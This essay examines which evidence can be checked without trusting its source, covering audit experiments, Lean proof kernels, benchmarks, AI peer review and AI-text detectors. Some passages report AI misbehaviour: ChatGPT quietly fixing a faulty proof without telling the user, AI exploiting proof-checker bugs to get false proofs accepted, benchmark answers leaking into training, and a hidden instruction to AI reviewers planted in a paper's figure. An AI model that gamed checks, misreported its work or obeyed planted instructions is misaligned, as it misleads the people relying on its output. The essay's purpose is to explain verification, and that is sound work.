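The difference wasn't due to the new rules having more honest auditors. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and those same firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. Extra profit probably doesn't explain it either, because the higher fee added about 21,000 rupees, while actually taking the measurements added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs.

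The new rules also reduced pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. It had cut off electricity or water at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Without a regulator willing to impose such penalties, better audits might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

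Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that each needs the others. With only repeat readings, auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency, and with only higher pay, plants could still bribe them. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. They also found signs, in a non-randomised comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy improved reports further in the second year.

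### Would it work for AI-assisted audits?

Random checks work well against mass-produced fraud. Suppose an audit firm fakes one report in ten. An inspector who picks 20 of its reports at random and checks them thoroughly has an 88% chance of finding at least one fake, whether the firm issued 500 reports or 50,000. The cost of checking doesn't have to grow with the number of reports, although the penalty still has to outweigh the gain from all the fakes. Random checks are much worse at catching a firm that occasionally issues a false report as a favour to a valued client. If one report in a hundred is false, the same 20 checks find one only 18% of the time.

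AI can further reduce the cost of some of the checking. Software could review every audit file instead of a fifth of them and flag conclusions written before the evidence arrived. That would catch what DeepDelver alleges but miss a careful forger, because invented minutes and doctored screenshots can agree with each other, and an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that helped with the audit.

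The engineering colleges in Gujarat checked the auditors' work by taking new samples from the same chimneys rather than rereading the paperwork. For a software company, a similar check would mean reading the security settings directly from its systems, which a program can do at little cost if the company grants access. It would also mean asking the directors whether the board meeting took place, which still requires a person to call them.

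Finding someone to run the scheme may be harder than doing the checks. In Gujarat a court had made audits compulsory, and the regulator could impose new rules on the plants. SOC 2 is voluntary, so a start-up that drew a strict auditor could instead offer its customers ISO 27001, a rival security certificate that Delve also sold. Large customers could prevent this by agreeing to accept only reports from auditors assigned by a common body. Vendors could still pay for the audits through a shared fund, as long as an auditor's fee and future work didn't depend on pleasing them. The Gujarat experiment does not show whether companies would accept this, because the researchers raised the money for the auditors' fees themselves.

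A single large customer could start by rechecking a random sample of its vendors each year and refusing reports from any audit firm whose work failed. Vendors who wanted to sell to that customer would then avoid auditors known for leniency instead of seeking them out. This would work only if the customer cared whether the reports were true, and a purchasing department that only needs a document for its files has little reason to pay for rechecks.

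Paying auditors for accuracy is risky if an AI system judges accuracy from the audit file. Auditors would then earn most by producing files that the system rates as accurate, and they could use the same system to write them. The Gujarat audits avoided this risk because the standard was a physical measurement, which an auditor could match reliably only by measuring too.

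## Which evidence can be checked without trusting whoever supplied it?

The engineering colleges in Gujarat exposed false audits because they could measure the chimneys themselves. Some claims are much easier to check. If a stranger claims to know two numbers that multiply to 8,633 and hands over 89 and 97, anyone can confirm the claim with one multiplication. The check works whether or not the stranger is honest, and whether the numbers came from a person, a computer or a lucky guess.

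Hard evidence is evidence that the receiver can verify, or that the candidate produced under supervision, which makes it difficult for AI to do the work instead. It can stay informative even when claims take no effort to produce, because false claims fail the check no matter how many are sent. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written for a computer to check.

### How a small program checks a proof

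Mathematicians rely on far more theorems than they can verify themselves, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a trust bottleneck. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, reduces the need for trust by letting people write statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step.

For example, in Lean, a number is even if it is twice some whole number. To show that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even, a proof has to supply a whole number whose double is that sum. If the proof supplies m + n, the kernel checks that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n), using a rule of arithmetic that it has already verified. If the proof used m + 2n instead, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject it.

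A mathematician can write the steps of a proof by hand, find them with a search program, or ask an AI model for a million lines of them. The kernel checks the finished steps by the same fixed rules in every case, so a reader has to trust the kernel but not the source of the steps.

Checking is also fast. One of the newer Lean kernels checks all 2.5 million or so lines of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Writing proofs in Lean used to take experts months or years. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

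Very large proofs are harder to check at home. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, so he borrowed a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic. Most readers would have to trust someone with a machine like that.

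### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

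About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This alone is weak evidence for Lean, because a single error spread through all three, and a manuscript picked at random had a 55% chance of having no code. The better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

Lean code verifies only the statements it formalizes, however. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code verifies only a corollary, so the conjecture still rests on the written argument. A reader who saw "includes Lean code" beside the title could easily have assumed that the code verified the conjecture.

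### When the checker has a bug

The kernel is itself a program, and people have found bugs that make it accept false proofs. On July 25, 2026, someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that a simple rule for halving or tripling numbers always leads to 1. Lean's kernel and an independently written one called nanoda both accepted it, according to the security site Openwall (2026). De Moura commented there that "this is going to keep happening" because AI is very good at exploiting such bugs.

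Lean (2026) explains in the notice of its fix that a single false proof could exploit both the flaw in Lean's kernel and an unrelated flaw in nanoda. The earlier arithmetic for independent judges assumes that nobody is searching for a case that fools them all. If someone is, two independent checkers give less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

A bad proof can also fool people even when the kernel has no flaw. The security firm Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that exploited a function that cuts up text to earn the blue tick marks Lean users normally look for. The Lean manual accordingly treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a stricter tool than the ticks.

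Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of the four, under close human supervision, along with a proof of its consistency that the official kernel checked. Another is a translation into a different programming language, which guards against faults in the software used to build the first. A kernel bug also does less lasting damage than a fault at an audit firm, because anyone can rerun the old proofs once developers fix the bug, while a thousand old audits would be hard to repeat.

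### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a statement follows from the rules, but not that it is the statement people intended. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any whole numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

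This mistake is fairly harmless, because a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set has a maximum, meaning that some point is at least as high as every point. If the translator swaps the order of "some" and "every", the claim becomes only that every point has some point at least as high. That is trivially true, since each point is as high as itself, and Lean would certify it.

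Older AI systems often changed the meaning of statements when translating them into Lean. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), a system built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean compiled 198 of the translations, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of those (27%) did not match the textbook. Showing the system Lean's error messages greatly increased the number that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the study's test of whether they kept the original meaning.

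Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, as a judge, rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but other models reviewed them more closely and found real errors in only four. However, textbook statements mostly use standard definitions, while research statements may need thousands of lines of new ones. The AI company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

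He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom could prove the theorem from them, presumably because a badly defined group would leave a gap in the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. The proof is evidence against errors that make the theorem false, but not against errors that make it easy to prove.

AI does not reliably catch errors in its own translations. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that, during work to formalise results in statistics, three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger rewrites of the proof until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

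A Lean proof can also differ from the argument in the paper it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a test in which a user gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT fixed the fault without saying so and returned a correct proof. The code verified the theorem, but the user's argument was still wrong.

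Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching estimate in the code needs five and is derived differently. The Lean proof settles the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper's reasoning still needs the same scrutiny as any other, though they do not allege a mistake in it. That scrutiny is important to mathematicians who read proofs to learn why something is true.

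*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the tests that Buzzard and others recommend. The formal statement should match one that people trust, the code should compile cleanly, the theorem it proves should be exactly the intended one, and an independent kernel should accept the proof. A mathematician is still needed only to check what the theorem means, which requires reading the statement and its definitions but not the proof. These tests don't show whether the theorem is interesting.

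### Tests and exams

Few qualities can be proved from rules the way theorems can. Other checks still reduce the need for trust, but each verifies less than people tend to assume.

| Evidence | What a pass verifies | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | The program gives the expected result on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right | Writing tests, and replacing them once they leak |
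| Rerun of a published analysis | The data and code produce the reported numbers | Whether the data are genuine and the conclusion follows | Access to the data and code |
| Supervised exam | This person could answer these questions that day without help | Long projects and work with tools | Rooms, invigilators and marking |
| Paid work trial | The candidate can deliver a sample of the job | Later effort, and who did the work if nobody watched | Pay and reviewing time for each candidate |

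Unlike tests, a proof covers every case. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, a thousand random tests have a 63% chance of exposing the fault. If whoever wrote the program could see the tests in advance, it may pass them all and still fail on other inputs.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI models, shows how such a signal can both overstate and understate ability. Models had to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests checked whether each fix worked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

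Suppose the tests wrongly reject correct fixes for a fifth of the problems. A model that can fix everything but has seen none of the answers scores 80%. Another model can fix only half of the problems unaided but has memorised the expected fixes for 60% of them. It passes all of those, plus 16% of the total from the remaining problems, and so scores 76%. A reader would think the two models were nearly equal. Hiding the tests, as Kaggle hides answers from its contestants, prevents memorisation but doesn't correct bad tests.

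### Checking research without judging it

Rerunning a paper's analysis requires its data, which isn't always available. A journal of the American Psychological Association retracted a paper on AI and confidence at work after its sole author refused to share the data with the editors, according to a report listed with Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. That article describes another paper, which had an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Its publisher retracted it too.

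AI is well suited to finding such problems in bulk. Maxim Topaz and colleagues used it to audit nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. Retraction Watch reports that about one paper in 277 had such a reference in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

An invented reference is strong evidence that a paper is bad, but a list with no invented references is very weak evidence that it is good. Suppose 2% of bad papers and 0.1% of good ones cite a work that does not exist. Finding such a citation multiplies the odds that a paper is bad by 20. Finding none multiplies the odds that it is good by only about 1.02, because 98% of bad papers pass the check, as do 99.9% of good ones.

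Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that machine checks work for integrity, meaning whether a paper is what it purports to be, but are much less reliable for ranking papers by scientific value. Hullman also argues that many proposals for AI review go from the first use to the second without justifying it.

Replication, which means repeating a study with new data, is a popular measure of quality. Hullman argues that successful replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to be true. A false claim that an AI model is better than its rivals can replicate every time if the test questions leaked into its training data. A real effect may fail to replicate because the new study was too small. Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman found that a replication helped show how strong an effect was relative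 to the noise, but did not help identify which results had the right direction.

Another proposal is to analyse the same data in many reasonable ways and trust results that keep appearing. Because those analyses are not a random sample, 90% agreement among them does not mean a result has a 90% chance of being true. They may also all rely on the same flawed measurement. Registering the analysis in advance, by contrast, penalises exploratory work that could not have been planned.

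Authors would also adapt to whatever a filter rewarded, at the expense of qualities that are harder to detect, such as better theory. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to hold off on AI-generated reviews until there is evidence that authors cannot game them. Hullman thinks authors could game any such system. She would instead have developers state what each check is evidence of, under which assumptions and for which decision. These are convincing reasons not to treat the checks as measures of quality, but they don't show that the checks would be worse at selecting papers than overworked human reviewers. Hullman does not propose banning AI from review.

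### Going back to the exam room

Supervision makes it clear who did the work, which probably explains why AI barely raised grades in the Texas courses that relied little on homework. Written exams also take fairly little staff time to supervise, even in large classes. One or two invigilators can supervise 80 students for two hours. Twenty-minute oral exams for the same students would take almost 27 hours, although they show more about how well each student understands the work.

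Some schools and employers have returned to supervised assessment. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students use for written exams, had risen by more than 30% in a year at Texas A&M University and by nearly 50% at the University of Florida. In June, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was bringing back at least one round of in-person interviews.

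These are isolated examples, and the Midwestern and Israeli studies of grades found little sign that lecturers had moved to supervised assessment in response to ChatGPT. This may be partly because an exam is a poor substitute for a term paper, which tests whether a student can develop an argument over weeks.

A paid work trial comes closer to the job itself, especially if candidates can use the same AI tools as they would at work. But trials are expensive for small jobs. Paying five freelancers $10 each for a sample adds 50% to the cost of a $100 job but only 1% to the cost of a $5,000 one. A remote trial shows what a candidate can deliver, possibly with a friend's help, so an employer who needs to know the candidate's own skill still has to watch them work.

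### How more supervision can leave employers knowing less

Vaccari shows that employers don't always learn more by supervising more of the work, because the company that sells AI help may respond by changing which candidates it sells to. This result comes from a model of AI-written applications in which candidates can also take a short supervised trial and only one company sells the AI.

Suppose being recognized as good is worth 1 to a candidate, and 95% of candidates are good. If no trial is available, good candidates can prove themselves only through written work. The AI company does best by selling to good candidates, who write enough to deter imitators, so the employer identifies everyone correctly.

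Suppose a regulator makes employers offer a trial that takes up to 0.9 units of effort from a bad candidate. Deterring a bad candidate takes a total cost of 1, so good candidates need only a little written work on top of the trial. The AI company's market among good candidates shrinks to about a tenth of its former size, and the company earns more by helping bad candidates blend in.

A bad candidate who takes the full trial and submits the same written work as everyone else passes for average, which is worth 0.95. Subtracting the effort of the trial leaves 0.05 to pay for the AI. Good candidates cannot take a longer trial, and if they wrote something slightly better, bad candidates could match it cheaply with AI. Everyone therefore looks the same, and the employer's average squared error rises from zero to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, the same as if nobody had sent a signal.

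A trial worth a full 1 would have deterred bad candidates by itself and left the AI company with nothing to sell. In this example, the danger comes from supervision that is almost long enough to do that. In another case, whenever the employer expands the trial, the company settles for less written work, which helps some bad candidates join in. This cancels up to half of the accuracy the expansion would otherwise have added.

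Vaccari's first example shows only that the reversal is possible. An employer who foresaw the reversal would keep the shorter trial, so it happens only with an outside requirement, such as a law or an accreditation rule, and a single AI company. Employers can avoid the problem by making one stage of assessment decisive instead of adding a little supervision to a process that still relies on written work.

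### Detecting AI

Many schools and publishers have tried to keep unsupervised work by using software to detect AI text, but error rates vary widely between tools. A detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Pangram's newer detector did far better in Emi's check on human-written reviews.

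Even a low error rate matters when schools check every essay. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a student who writes 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation, assuming the errors are independent. The chance that a flag is correct depends on how many essays are AI-written. If the same detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and a tenth of all essays are AI-written, 91% of its flags are correct. If only one essay in a hundred is AI-written, 48% of its flags are correct.

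Accused students cannot check the verdict themselves, as they could check a multiplication or a Lean proof. They can only offer other evidence, such as earlier drafts, or sit a supervised test on the same material. A flag is therefore a better reason to hold such a test than to impose a penalty.

Detectors and labels show how something was made, not how good it is. An AI-written proof that a proof assistant's kernel accepts is as sound as a human-written one, and a review written by a person can still be careless. Origin matters when the work is supposed to be evidence about a person, as an essay is evidence of what a student has learned. It matters much less to someone who only wants to use the work.

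Voluntary labels are also weak because the people with the most to hide have the least reason to use them, as curl found with its bug reports. A digital signature on a file is harder to fake. It can prove who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. A missing signature proves very little, because anyone can copy the contents into a new file without it.
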